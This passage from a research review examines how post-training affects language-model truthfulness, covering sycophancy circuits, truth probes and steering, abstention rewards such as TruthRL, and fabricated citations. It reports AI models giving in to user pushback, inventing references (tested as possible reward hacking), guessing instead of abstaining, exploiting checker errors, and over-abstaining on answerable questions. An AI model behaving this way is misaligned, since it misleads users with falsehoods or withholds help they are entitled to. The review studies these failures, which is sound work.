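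"Doubled" probably overstates the change. Heads chosen because they are strongest in one model will tend to look weaker in any other, and the increase across all the early heads was closer to a third. The prompts also differed, because the post-trained model received a chat and the base model received plain text containing the bare statement "The answer is (B)". The comparison covers only one pair of models.

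The results fit Yao and colleagues' finding that claims in the prompt sway base models too. Post-training seems to strengthen a tendency that begins in pretraining.

The mechanism differs when the user expresses doubt without proposing another answer. When the user wrote just "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", only four of the ten strongest early heads were also among the ten strongest when the user proposed an answer. Several of the heads that mattered only for this kind of pushback strongly encoded the model's original, correct answer, and Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress it. They didn't look for these heads in the base model. That check would have been useful because Yao and colleagues traced this form of sycophancy, giving in to pushback, to post-training.

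### Where the studies agree and conflict

In these studies, post-training left much of a model's factual information in place. The shop assistant's estimates didn't rise along with its claims, truth directions for simple facts carried over from the base model, and the heads that retrieve answers hardly changed. Post-training did change how much other things, such as a customer's hopes or a user's opinion, influenced the answer. This fits the earlier evidence that feedback mostly draws out or redirects what a model already has.

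Du and colleagues claim that post-training preserves a model's internal representation of truth, while Ying and colleagues find that it reorganises that representation. The two results are mostly compatible because the studies tested different things. In both, probes for ordinary facts still work on ordinary facts after post-training. The change is in how those facts relate to answers given under social pressure. A probe from a base model can therefore safely be used to check simple statements in the post-trained version, but it may not detect when the model is flattering someone.

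Their steering results are harder to reconcile. Du and colleagues' directions easily reversed true-or-false labels, while Ying and colleagues' general direction slightly worsened the choice of answers. The two teams built their directions from different data and measured different outcomes. Labelling a statement and producing an answer may also rely on different parts of the model, so success in steering one is weak evidence about the other.

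The deepest disagreement is over whether a model that says something false still represents the true answer internally. Liang and colleagues describe an internal estimate that persists even when the model's statement departs from it. The pushback results suggest something similar, since the correct answer is present in the model while other components act against it. But Chen and colleagues found that when the user names a wrong answer, the model takes in that opinion before it has retrieved anything, and its answer heads then retrieve the wrong answer. When the model replies, there is little sign that it first retrieved a correct answer and then withheld it. "Knows but doesn't say" therefore describes the shop assistant fairly well, but it may be a poor description of a model that a user has led into a mistake.

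None of these experiments isolates what human preferences contribute. The shop assistant's raters were simulated, and the other three studies mainly compare base models with finished ones, which have also been through supervised fine-tuning. Du and colleagues also tested a version of Llama with supervised fine-tuning alone, and its truth direction was similar too. But that version was trained on a different developer's data and wasn't a stage on the way to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the difference between them can't be attributed to preference training. Ai2 releases its models from every stage of post-training, so repeating the opinion-head and sycophancy-probe measurements on each one would show whether the change comes with the example answers, the comparisons or the automatic rewards.

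## How truthful can a model become without human preferences?

Models can become much more truthful without anyone comparing their answers, and in some tests they have done better than models trained with RLHF. But every method tried so far relies on some human judgement. People write the instructions, label the examples, choose the questions or compile the reference works, and the gain depends a good deal on what they supply.

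### Asking the model to be careful

The cheapest method is to change the prompt and leave the model alone. The prompt that made GPT-3 more truthful on TruthfulQA introduced a Professor Smith, whose instructions were to take each question literally, research it carefully, avoid common myths and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. Six sample questions with the professor's answers followed. GPT-3's default prompt contained the same six, so the instructions made the difference. Lin and colleagues also tried other prompts on the largest GPT-3:

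| Prompt | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| Sample questions with correct answers (default) | 20.4% | 18.2% |
| The question alone | 28.9% | 23.4% |
| The question as part of a blog post | 35.7% | 24.0% |
| The question as part of an online chat | 47.5% | 23.3% |
| Professor Smith | 58.1% | 21.4% |
| Sample answers from a conspiracy theorist | 12.5% | 10.9% |

The conspiracy-theorist prompt made GPT-3 clearly worse, but no prompt made it much better at giving answers that were both true and informative. A prompt asking for careful answers did slightly worse on that measure than the question alone.

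Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had more success with a prompt called URIAL. In about 1,000 tokens, it describes a helpful, honest and polite assistant and gives three questions with model answers. GPT-4 graded the factual accuracy of the resulting answers from 1 to 5 on 800 requests:

| Base model | Plain prompt | URIAL | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
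| Llama-2-7b | 3.14 | 4.16 | 4.26 |
| Llama-2-70b | 3.78 | 4.65 | 4.54 |
| Mistral-7b | not reported | 4.50 | 4.29 |

The post-trained Llama models were trained with RLHF, while the Mistral model had only supervised fine-tuning. GPT-4 can miss errors about facts it doesn't know, so its grades are weaker evidence than an answer key would be.

The idea for URIAL came from comparing Llama-2-7b with its chat version. The researchers had the chat model write an answer, then checked how the base model ranked each token given the same preceding text. The chat model's token was the base model's top choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The two models differed mostly on words such as "However" and "Thank", and on the openings of refusals. The researchers take this as support for the "superficial alignment hypothesis" that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities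 in pretraining, while post-training teaches it which style and format to use.

Counting tokens is a poor way to measure a change in truthfulness, though. In "The capital of Australia is Canberra", one word decides whether the sentence is true. The base model was also continuing the chat model's text. After "No, cracking your knuckles does not", it will probably continue correctly, but on its own it might have started with "Yes". The two models differed most in the first few tokens, which often determine whether an answer endorses a misconception or rejects it.

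Later studies found that prompting falls short of post-training. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL on MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations out of 10. GPT-4's base model scored 6.50 with URIAL, and the post-trained GPT-4 scored 8.99. Most of that gap came from the second turn, which URIAL's examples don't cover. Some of URIAL's success also came from always picking the most probable token and penalising repetition. With those settings and no prompt, a base Mistral model scored 6.61 on the first turn, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. However, MT-Bench measures how well a model follows instructions, and a model can follow them badly without saying anything false.

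*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) gave a base model only the shallow part of what post-training teaches, roughly the changes in wording. The model became safe and less toxic, but it still scored lower than the fully post-trained model on TruthfulQA and school maths.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) suggests why the two sides disagree. It measures how long a program must be to get a given level of performance from a model. Post-trained models need much shorter programs than base models to reach the same strong performance. On this view, the base model may already have the ability, but a prompt of three examples may be too short to bring it out.

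URIAL also draws on human preferences. Its makers modelled the sample answers on ChatGPT's style, which they attribute to a reward model trained on human feedback, and took the description of the assistant from Llama-2's chat version. So the prompt passes on some of what earlier raters taught other models.

### Steering towards truth

If a base model's activity already separates true statements from false ones, developers could push that activity towards the true side while the model writes. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) did this in *Inference-Time Intervention*, using LLaMA-7B and labelled answers from TruthfulQA. They fed the model each question with an answer and trained a separate probe on every attention head. The best probe classified 83% of held-out answers correctly, though many did no better than chance.

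They kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. For each one they calculated a truth direction $\theta$ from the averages for true and false answers, as in Marks and Tegmark's probes, and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the activations along it. Whenever the model wrote a token, they changed the head's output $h$ to

$$h + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

with a strength $\alpha$ of 15. The model's parameters otherwise stay the same, and the extra computation is close to zero.

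Finding the directions took about 40 questions, which come with roughly 300 labelled answers, and choosing the settings took about 40 more. The researchers gave other methods the same small share of TruthfulQA for comparison. The combined score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones:

| LLaMA-7B | True | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 31.6% | 30.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47.1% | 36.1% |
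| Steering | 49.1% | 43.5% |
| Example answers in the prompt | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Steering and example answers | 53.5% | 51.4% |

Steering beat fine-tuning, but putting the examples in the prompt worked better than either. On multiple-choice questions, steering with this little data raised accuracy only from 25.7% to 25.9%. In Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, steering doubled the combined score from 32.5% to 65.1%, although finding the directions used half of TruthfulQA in this case. Stronger steering eventually makes a model answer "I have no comment" to more and more questions, so choosing the strength means trading truthfulness against usefulness.

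The directions helped only modestly on other material. Without adjustment, they raised accuracy from 46.6% to 51.3% on real search queries, from 89.6% to 91.1% on trivia and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. This fits Ying and colleagues' later finding that steering with a general truth direction did little to improve factual answers.

This method needs human judgement only to label which answers are true. Li and colleagues needed those labels for a few dozen questions, whereas InstructGPT's raters ranked answers to tens of thousands of prompts.

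### Training on a model's own confidence

Base models are often well calibrated, so their confidence could replace human preference labels. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) used Llama-1-7b's confidence to rank short biographies it had written, ten for each of 296 well-known people. GPT-3.5 split each biography into separate claims and turned each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" Llama-1-7b then answered each question 20 times, and the claim's score was the share of answers that matched the most common one. The researchers paired the biographies, marked the one with the higher average score in each pair as preferred, and trained on these pairs with DPO.

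They also ranked biographies by how many of their claims Wikipedia supported. These are the results for Llama-2-7b on 59 new people, as counted by an automatic check against Wikipedia:

| Llama-2-7b | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1% |
| Meta's RLHF version | 19.0 | 6.4 | 74.8% |
| Steering | 18.5 | 5.8 | 76.0% |
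| Ranking by confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6% |
| Ranking by Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5% |

Ranking by confidence made the model more accurate than Meta's RLHF had, but the biographies contained far fewer correct facts. The scoring method may explain this. Suppose a biography says that Ma plays the flute, but 19 of the model's 20 answers say the cello. The claim still scores 95%, because the score measures how consistent the answers are, not whether the claim matches them. Training on such scores rewards a model more for sticking to subjects on which its answers are consistent than for stating correct facts about them. It could learn to leave out Anna Weber's birthday, which is an improvement, but leaving things out also removes some true statements.

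The loss isn't inevitable. When Tian and colleagues applied the same training to Meta's RLHF version, correct facts rose from 19.0 to 20.9 per biography and wrong ones fell from 6.4 to 4.8, so training on confidence can evidently improve a model already trained on human preferences.

In the confidence version, nobody marked biographies true or false, but GPT-3.5, which was itself trained on human feedback, was used to identify claims and phrase the question. When a simple program that picked out names replaced GPT-3.5 in one comparison, the share of correct facts in biographies was 69% instead of 84%, though the switch made no difference on medical questions. The researchers also chose famous people with Wikipedia pages, about whom a model's confidence is more likely to be well founded.

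### Labels that fit together

Burns and colleagues tried to find truth without labels by looking for consistent answers inside a model, but their method often found something other than truth. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that requires more than consistency. Internal coherence maximization (ICM) has a base model label a set of claims so that each label is easy to predict from all the others, then trains the model on those labels.

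Suppose the set contains claims about capitals, knuckles and the Empire State Building, each marked "True" or "False". To score the labels, ICM hides one, shows the model the rest, and records the probability the model gives to the hidden label. It does this for every claim $x_i$ with label $y_i$ and computes

$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled claims}) - I$$

where $I$ counts contradictions between labels and $\alpha$ is usually 50. If the model predicts each of four hidden labels with a probability of 0.9, the first term is −21. If the labels follow no pattern and it can only guess, the term is −139. A contradiction costs just a point or two, so predictability does most of the work.

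Trying every combination of labels would take far too long. ICM therefore starts with eight random labels and proceeds one claim at a time:

1. It picks a claim, usually one it hasn't labelled yet, and gives it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the others.
2. It looks for contradictions, such as two different answers to the same question both marked "True", and changes the labels to whichever consistent pair scores best.
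3. It keeps the result if $U$ has gone up. If $U$ has gone down, it sometimes keeps the result anyway, mostly early in the search, to avoid getting stuck.

ICM can correct early mistakes because it can return to claims it has already labelled. Accuracy fell only moderately even when all eight starting labels were wrong.

On TruthfulQA, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B reached 90.9% accuracy after training on its own labels. Training on the benchmark's human-written labels gave 92.0%, a difference about as large as the margin of error. Training on labels from GPT-4o gave 81.9%, and the method of Burns and colleagues gave 63.0%. The researchers thought the result was too good to be true, so they repeated the experiment with a file that contained no labels. One of them also independently reproduced the findings with different code on a base version of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

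This is some of the best evidence that a base model can tell truth from popular belief. Labels that marked every widespread myth "True" might be just as predictable, and the formula does not penalize them. Apparently the word "True" in the prompt was enough for the model to use truth, rather than popular belief, as the basis for its labels.

As in other tests with TruthfulQA, though, the debunking style of the true answers may have helped Llama 3.1 pick them out, and the answers may have been in its pretraining data. Wen and colleagues reply that the model scored only about 60% without further training, but a model pretrained on the answers might also fail to use them until it was trained further.

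ICM can't find a concept the model doesn't already have. The researchers showed this by inventing a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, then having ICM label which of two poems was better. It did no better than chance, since the model's idea of a good poem doesn't involve the sun. ICM should have the same problem with facts missing from the training text, such as a person's birthday, which can't be predicted from labels for other people's birthdays.

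Another danger is that unsupervised methods may elicit a concept other than truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) points out that a dataset may contain a feature that is more prominent to the model than truth and that people fail to notice. It tests ICM and similar methods on maths problems with such features added on purpose. If every wrong solution in a set happened to be long, for example, labels for length and truth would be identical, and nobody could tell from the score which the model had learned.

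Humans remain involved in other ways. They choose the claims, word the question and supply the rule about contradictions. That rule is rough, since many TruthfulQA questions have several true answers, and removing it made the TruthfulQA results only moderately worse. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) adds that the search for coherent labels is unsupervised but the whole training pipeline is semi-supervised. In its analysis, the most coherent labels are those that the pretrained model can describe most briefly. Which labels those are depends on the model's pretraining text, most of which people wrote.

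In the largest test of ICM, Wen and colleagues had the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs of answers by which was "more helpful, harmless, and honest". They built a reward model from the labels and used it to train an assistant. The assistant scored about as well on average as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code. The scores came from another Anthropic reward model, and the study doesn't report truthfulness separately. The test is good evidence that a base model can replace many human raters, but not that the resulting assistant makes fewer false statements.

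### Correcting facts before post-training

All these methods start from a finished base model and draw on what it has already learned. Developers can also change what the model learns, for example by filtering the training text more heavily, as DeepMind did for Gopher. In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) instead extend pretraining with direct corrections, arguing that common facts crowd out rare ones. If a text mentions red shoes from one brand a thousand times and blue shoes from another brand once, a model may learn that shoes are red and ignore the brand.

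The researchers take questions about obscure subjects and have the base model list its 50 most likely answers. When they asked Qwen what Yungay is the capital of, it ranked the correct answer, Yungay Province, 29th, with a probability of almost zero. For each type of question, they collect the wrong answers that the model ranks as most likely. They then use DPO to train the model to prefer the correct answer to these wrong ones, while also training it to predict the correct answer as ordinary text.

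Accuracy on PopQA rose from 13.1% to 37.7% for the base version of Qwen3-4B and from 19.4% to 63.4% for Qwen3-14B. The full gain required both parts of the training. For the smaller model, text prediction alone gave 30.0%, and DPO alone lowered accuracy to 9.7%. DPO rewards only the gap in likelihood between two answers, so it can make the wrong answer less likely without making the right one more likely. The models mostly kept their other abilities, although the smaller model's score on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell from 71.8% to 66.1%.

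The gains are less impressive than they look, because the model seems to have been tested on the same facts it was trained on. Liu and colleagues describe a version of PopQA with 12,518 questions, repeated three times to make about 38,000 training examples, and don't mention setting any questions aside for testing. The results therefore show that a model can memorise corrections, and does so better when it also unlearns the wrong answers it tends to give, but not that it becomes more truthful about anything else.

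PretrainRL uses the preference-training algorithm without human preferences. It always treats the correct answer as the preferred one, whether or not a rater would have liked it, so its signal is corrective in the strict sense. But the answers come from Wikidata, a volunteer-maintained database. If Wikidata listed the wrong birthday for Anna Weber, PretrainRL would teach the model that date and train it to reject the others.

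## Can training teach a model to say it does not know?

Training on corrections can teach a model Anna Weber's birthday if Wikidata lists it, but if no source does, the model should say that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues point out that some real questions are unanswerable whatever the model's size or search tools, so more knowledge won't remove the need for such answers. Experiments since 2025 show that training can make models abstain much more often when they would otherwise be wrong. For this to work, a wrong answer has to score lower than an admission of ignorance, and on most tests it doesn't.

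### Why a guess beats silence

On most tests a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing. A guess with probability $p$ of being right is then worth $p$ points on average, and "I don't know" is worth zero. Kalai and colleagues conclude that guessing is the best strategy however unsure the model is. A model that picks a random date for each of 3,650 people like Anna Weber will get about ten right and make about 3,640 false statements, but it will still outscore a model that answers "I don't know" every time.

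Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers this way and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model score answers from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing invented details. Search tools don't remove the incentive to guess, since a guess can still earn credit when the search finds nothing.

Test scores influence how models behave because developers use them to choose between training methods and versions of a model, and because reinforcement learning with automatic checks often uses the same scoring rules for its reward. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors. A developer who looked only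 at accuracy would have picked o4-mini. Kalai and colleagues infer this pressure to guess from the scoring rules, but they don't measure how much hallucination it causes.

### A price for wrong answers

Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold $t$ and subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer, with zero for abstaining. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 preprint gives 2 here, a slip that the *Nature* version corrects.) A guess is then worth

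$$p - 3(1-p) = 4p - 3$$

which is positive only if $p$ is above 75%. At 60% confidence a guess is worth 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain. At 80% it is worth 0.2, so the model should answer.

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, and some school exams do it. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, so that a model can guess freely in a quiz and hold back when mistakes are serious. In *Nature*, they tested stated penalties on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree.

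When the questions didn't mention scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also accuracy, which fell from 49% to 36% for Grok 4 and from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the questions stated a penalty of one point, the safeguard raised all four models' scores. Stating the penalty helped even without the safeguard. With the penalty applied in both cases, GPT-5 scored 0.05 per question when the questions left it out and 0.18 when they stated it.

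The models still guessed too much. With a stated penalty of 3 points and no safeguard, all four scored below zero, so a model that never answered would have scored higher. They evidently needed training as well as instructions to abstain at the right times. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary users rarely state a threshold.

### Three levels of reward

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026), first released in September 2025, adds a penalty of this kind to training. A correct answer earns +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. Another language model grades the answers, so human raters' preferences don't affect the reward. If a guess has probability $p$ of being correct, its expected reward is $2p - 1$, which is higher than the reward for abstaining when $p$ is above 50%.

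For each question the model writes several answers, and the algorithm makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose the model gives three wrong dates and one "I don't know". If every answer that isn't correct scores −1, all four score the same and the model learns nothing from them. If a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, the average is −0.75, so the abstention becomes more likely and the wrong dates less likely. But if the model gives two correct answers, one wrong one and one abstention, the average is 0.25 and abstaining becomes less likely. The same reward can therefore encourage abstention on hard questions and discourage it on easy ones.

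Wei and colleagues mainly trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both already post-trained. They trained the models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, the last two of which require combining several facts. The models answered either from memory or with retrieved documents. Each cell below gives the percentage of wrong answers, then of correct ones, averaged over the four sets; the rest are abstentions.

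| Model | Before | After RLHF | After right-or-wrong reward | After TruthRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, from memory | 61.4 / 22.7 | 62.5 / 21.8 | 70.6 / 28.6 | 12.9 / 18.6 |
| Llama, from memory | 53.1 / 32.1 | 57.8 / 20.7 | 63.3 / 36.7 | 20.5 / 31.0 |
| Qwen, with documents | 46.5 / 38.6 | 45.6 / 41.8 | 50.1 / 47.9 | 14.6 / 37.6 |
| Llama, with documents | 54.1 / 37.7 | 49.6 / 42.9 | 47.7 / 52.2 | 18.8 / 44.4 |

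TruthRL cut wrong answers by 32 to 49 percentage points. Accuracy rose only when Llama had documents and fell slightly in the other three settings, so most of the improvement came from replacing wrong answers with abstentions. The right-or-wrong reward produced the most correct answers but almost eliminated abstention, as we would expect from Kalai and colleagues' argument. RLHF changed the rate of wrong answers by less than five points in either direction, though this was one implementation on small models.

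The abstentions were mostly on questions the model could not answer. On a subset of CRAG questions that almost none of the methods could answer, Llama with TruthRL abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong on the rest, while the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards was wrong on nearly all of them. The larger Llama-3.3-70B had less room to improve. With documents provided, TruthRL reduced its wrong answers from 28.6% to 21.0%.

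Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and +0.5 for abstaining, instead of 0. With these rewards, guessing scores better on average than abstaining when the chance of being correct is above 25% or 75%, respectively. On CRAG, the model abstained on 15% of questions at −0.5, 24% at 0 and 34% at +0.5, so developers can adjust how cautious a model becomes. The researchers call the neutral reward the best of the three. But their measure of truthfulness, like that reward, subtracts wrong answers from correct ones and counts abstentions as zero, so a different measure could favour a different setting.

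### Preferring facts and spotting gaps

*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* uses preference pairs but corrects them for factual accuracy. It adds invented false answers to a public collection of comparisons, and GPT-4o-mini labels each answer as factual or not. If the preferred answer is labeled false and the rejected one true, the method swaps them. For example, if a rater preferred a fluent sentence naming Sydney as Australia's capital to the single word "Canberra", the swap would make "Canberra" the preferred answer. When both answers have the same label, the original preference stands.

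It also changes the DPO loss for pairs with one true and one false answer:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta(m - \lambda)\big)$$

Here $m$ measures how much more the model favours the true answer than it did before training, and $\lambda$ is 100, compared with zero in standard DPO. When $\beta$ is 0.1 and $m$ reaches 50, the pull towards the true answer falls to 0.7% of its maximum in standard DPO but stays above 99% with $\lambda$ at 100.

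Standard DPO increased hallucination in five of the seven models tested, while the corrected version reduced it in six. Qwen2-7B's rate rose from 18.2% to 23.8% with standard DPO but fell to 8.2% with the corrected version. Only Gemma-2-2B got worse with the corrected version, rising from 9.8% to 11.6%. The corrected version does not explicitly reward abstaining, so it teaches a model to avoid false answers but not what to do when it has no true one.

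In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a model to recognise questions that can't be answered from the information given, such as finding the value of $x^2 + y$ when $y$ is never defined. For these questions, the model received a reward of 0.3 for "I don't know" and another 0.7 if it correctly explained what was missing. For answerable questions, it received 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know".

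The resulting 3-billion-parameter model abstained on 68.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 9.4%, and explained the problem correctly on 55.1%, up from 0.6%. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, abstained on only 52.2% of them. Abstain-R1's reward trains a model to notice gaps in a question, which is a different skill from the one TruthRL trains, and it would discourage the model from admitting gaps in its own knowledge. For example, Anna Weber has a birthday, so a question about it could appear in the training data as answerable. A model that did not know the date would then score 0 for a wrong guess and −1 for saying "I don't know."

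### When the checker is wrong

All these methods replace raters with a checker, which can also make mistakes. Suppose the checker accepts a share $s$ of correct answers and a share $f$ of wrong ones. With TruthRL's reward, a guess now pays when

$$2\big[ps + (1-p)f\big] - 1 > 0$$

With a perfect checker, a model scores better on average by answering than by abstaining when it is more than 50% confident. If the checker accepts every correct answer but also 30% of wrong ones, that threshold falls to about 29%, so the model learns to guess more. Raters who miss errors cause the same problem. If the checker instead rejects 60% of correct answers, even a model that is certain and right loses 0.2 points on average by answering, so its best policy is never to answer.

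Something like the second case happened when Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model checker with a simple rule. Wrong answers fell to 3.6%, but the truthfulness score was −3.6, so the model gave almost no correct answers. A simple rule probably rejects many correct answers because of their wording, though they didn't report how often this one did.

A checker's systematic errors are worse than random ones, because a model can learn which falsehoods the checker accepts. They are also easy to miss if the same checker scores the tests. In the factuality-aware study, GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and measured hallucination, so any falsehood it misjudged as true would have counted as a fact both times. Abstain-R1 used a strict small checker for training and a stronger one for testing. TruthRL kept its advantage with judges from three model families, so it is unlikely that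 the model had merely learned one judge's quirks. But changing the judge doesn't correct errors in the reference answers.

### Sources that don't exist

A made-up reference looks as good as a real one to anyone who doesn't check it. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested whether post-training encourages such references because they make an answer look well supported. Naboulsi made the hypotheses, statistical models and exclusion rules public before giving any model a question.

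The 900 questions covered US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. A third were about well-known works, a third were about real but obscure works with 2 to 49 citations, and a third asked for works that don't exist. A model is unlikely to remember the obscure works, so it can't cite them any better than the non-existent ones. If fabrication came only from this inability, its rates should be similar for both kinds of question. Naboulsi predicted that if it came from a reward for looking well sourced, it should rise most steeply during post-training for questions about obscure works, which an honest model could say it didn't know.

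Naboulsi tested Tülu 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 13B at four stages, from base model to final release. On the obscure works, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. Most of this rise came early in post-training. Across all the questions, the odds of fabrication were 10 times the base model's after supervised fine-tuning and 17 times after both DPO and the final stage.

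Contrary to the prediction, fabrication rose about as steeply for well-known works as for obscure ones. When Naboulsi added three more models, it rose slightly less for the obscure works. Fabrication also rose more slowly for works that don't exist.

The low starting figure is partly because base models rarely cite anything. Only 5% of OLMo 2's base answers contained a citation, compared with 55% after supervised fine-tuning and 76% in the final version. Supervised fine-tuning may teach a model that good answers have references, so it supplies them whether or not it knows any.

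The wording of the request also mattered. Asking for at least two citations raised fabrication in post-trained models from 34% to 74%, while asking for a long answer without mentioning sources raised it only to about 45%. Three base models fabricated less when asked for citations, but a fourth, Qwen2.5-72B, fabricated more. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, because instruction-following could explain the same results. Settling this would require changing the reward during training and checking whether fabrication changes with it.

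A probe trained on the activity of Tülu 3 8B as it wrote citations distinguished fabricated citations from real ones on new questions, with a score of 0.886, where chance is 0.5. A probe trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance. So the model's activity contained information about which citations were fabricated, but not along a general truth direction.

### A late signal to abstain

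Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers. They compared the model's scores, just before the first word of its reply, for the most likely token to begin an answer and the most likely token to begin an admission such as "I don't know". The difference predicted whether the model would answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B scored the answering token 3.25 higher, making it about 26 times as likely as the abstaining one.

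Ten post-trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters showed larger differences on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, so they had some information about which were which. They still favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the components responsible by attaching an adjustable gate to every attention head and feed-forward block. They trained the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, then pushed all of them towards open and, separately, towards closed. The components whose gates resisted made up the circuit, typically about 5% of the total. Components that favoured answering tended to come in earlier layers, and the later ones that favoured abstaining often couldn't reverse the preference that had already built up.

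Amplifying the late components up to threefold reduced wrongly answered cases from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised needless abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. A small classifier that read each component's contribution separately made the right decision 12 percentage points more often than the models did and reduced needless abstentions to 12.7%. The models therefore contained useful information that they didn't use well, which may be why a simple reward like TruthRL's can be so effective.

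Nguyen and colleagues didn't examine wrong answers to answerable questions, so the circuit may not be involved when a model lacks a fact such as a birthday. They also didn't study base models, so it's unclear whether post-training created the early push to answer or strengthened an existing one.

### How often leading models guess

The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. The *Nature* results from Kalai and colleagues allow the same calculation for four leading models of late 2025. When SimpleQA's questions didn't mention scoring, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 37% correctly and 30% wrongly and abstained on the rest, which gives a rate of about 48%. The rate was about 86% for GPT-5, 92% for Grok 4 and 97% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rate even though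 it was also the most accurate of the four.

These rates don't show how often a model is wrong overall. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was twice Claude Opus 4.5's, but the two models gave wrong answers to about the same share of all questions (28% and 30%, respectively) because Gemini answered far more of them correctly. A model that declined every question would score 0%, the best possible rate.

The rates also don't show what kind of training produced them. Claude Opus 4.5's lower rate could come from a penalty for wrong answers, examples of abstention, or raters who liked caution. To separate these causes, researchers would need to test the same model at different stages of training, as in Naboulsi's study.

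### What abstention costs

Training with TruthRL produced 6 to 10 percentage points fewer correct answers than training with the right-or-wrong reward, but 29 to 58 points fewer wrong ones. If a correct answer earns one point and an abstention earns none, TruthRL scores higher in all four settings as long as a wrong answer loses more than about 0.3 points. Wrong answers to medical or legal questions easily warrant a penalty that large, though wrong answers in brainstorming perhaps do not.

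Some methods lose far more correct answers. Wei and colleagues tested an older one that trains a model to say "I don't know" to questions it got wrong in all of 256 attempts. After this training on CRAG, the model abstained on 91% of school maths problems and solved 2%, down from 83%. With TruthRL it solved 85%. Abstain-R1 answered 57.2% of answerable questions correctly, compared with 67.5% for a version trained without unanswerable ones. When its developers removed the penalty for needless abstention, it said "I don't know" to 36% of the questions it should have answered.

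Nearly all this evidence comes from short questions with a single answer, and the same scoring works poorly for longer answers. Suppose a biography contains 20 independent claims, each 95% likely to be true. The chance that all are true is 36%, so if one error made the whole answer wrong, a model that answers only when it is at least 50% likely to be right would refuse to write it. A sensible reward would have to score each claim and let the model leave out the doubtful ones, but checking every claim takes much more work.

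Training also needs questions with answers that someone can check, but the habit of abstaining can extend to other questions. TruthRL trained on CRAG alone and reduced wrong answers on the other datasets too. A model that has learned to abstain when its confidence is low could abstain when asked for Anna Weber's birthday, even if nobody knows the date. The habit would help less with widespread myths, because a model can be confident in them. Where experts disagree, there is no agreed answer to train on, so developers have to go back to asking raters which reply they prefer.

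## Does a model need correction before its words can aim at truth?

Training with rewards such as TruthRL's makes a model's false statements rarer. Some philosophers think that rewarding true answers also gives something in the model the function of being right about the world. On their view, nothing in a base model has that function, because its training only adjusted it to match text. Others hold that a base model's words are already about the world, and some critics doubt that feedback could give a model beliefs at all.

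The dispute mixes questions about reference, representation and belief, which may have different answers. The word "Canberra" in a model's output might refer to the city even if nothing inside the model represents the city. A model might also represent the city, accurately or not, without believing anything about it.

### Functions and mistakes

Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, but smoke can't be wrong about fire, even when it comes from a machine in a theatre. A theory of representation has to explain how a representation, unlike smoke, can be wrong, and it has to do so without relying on somebody who interprets the representation.

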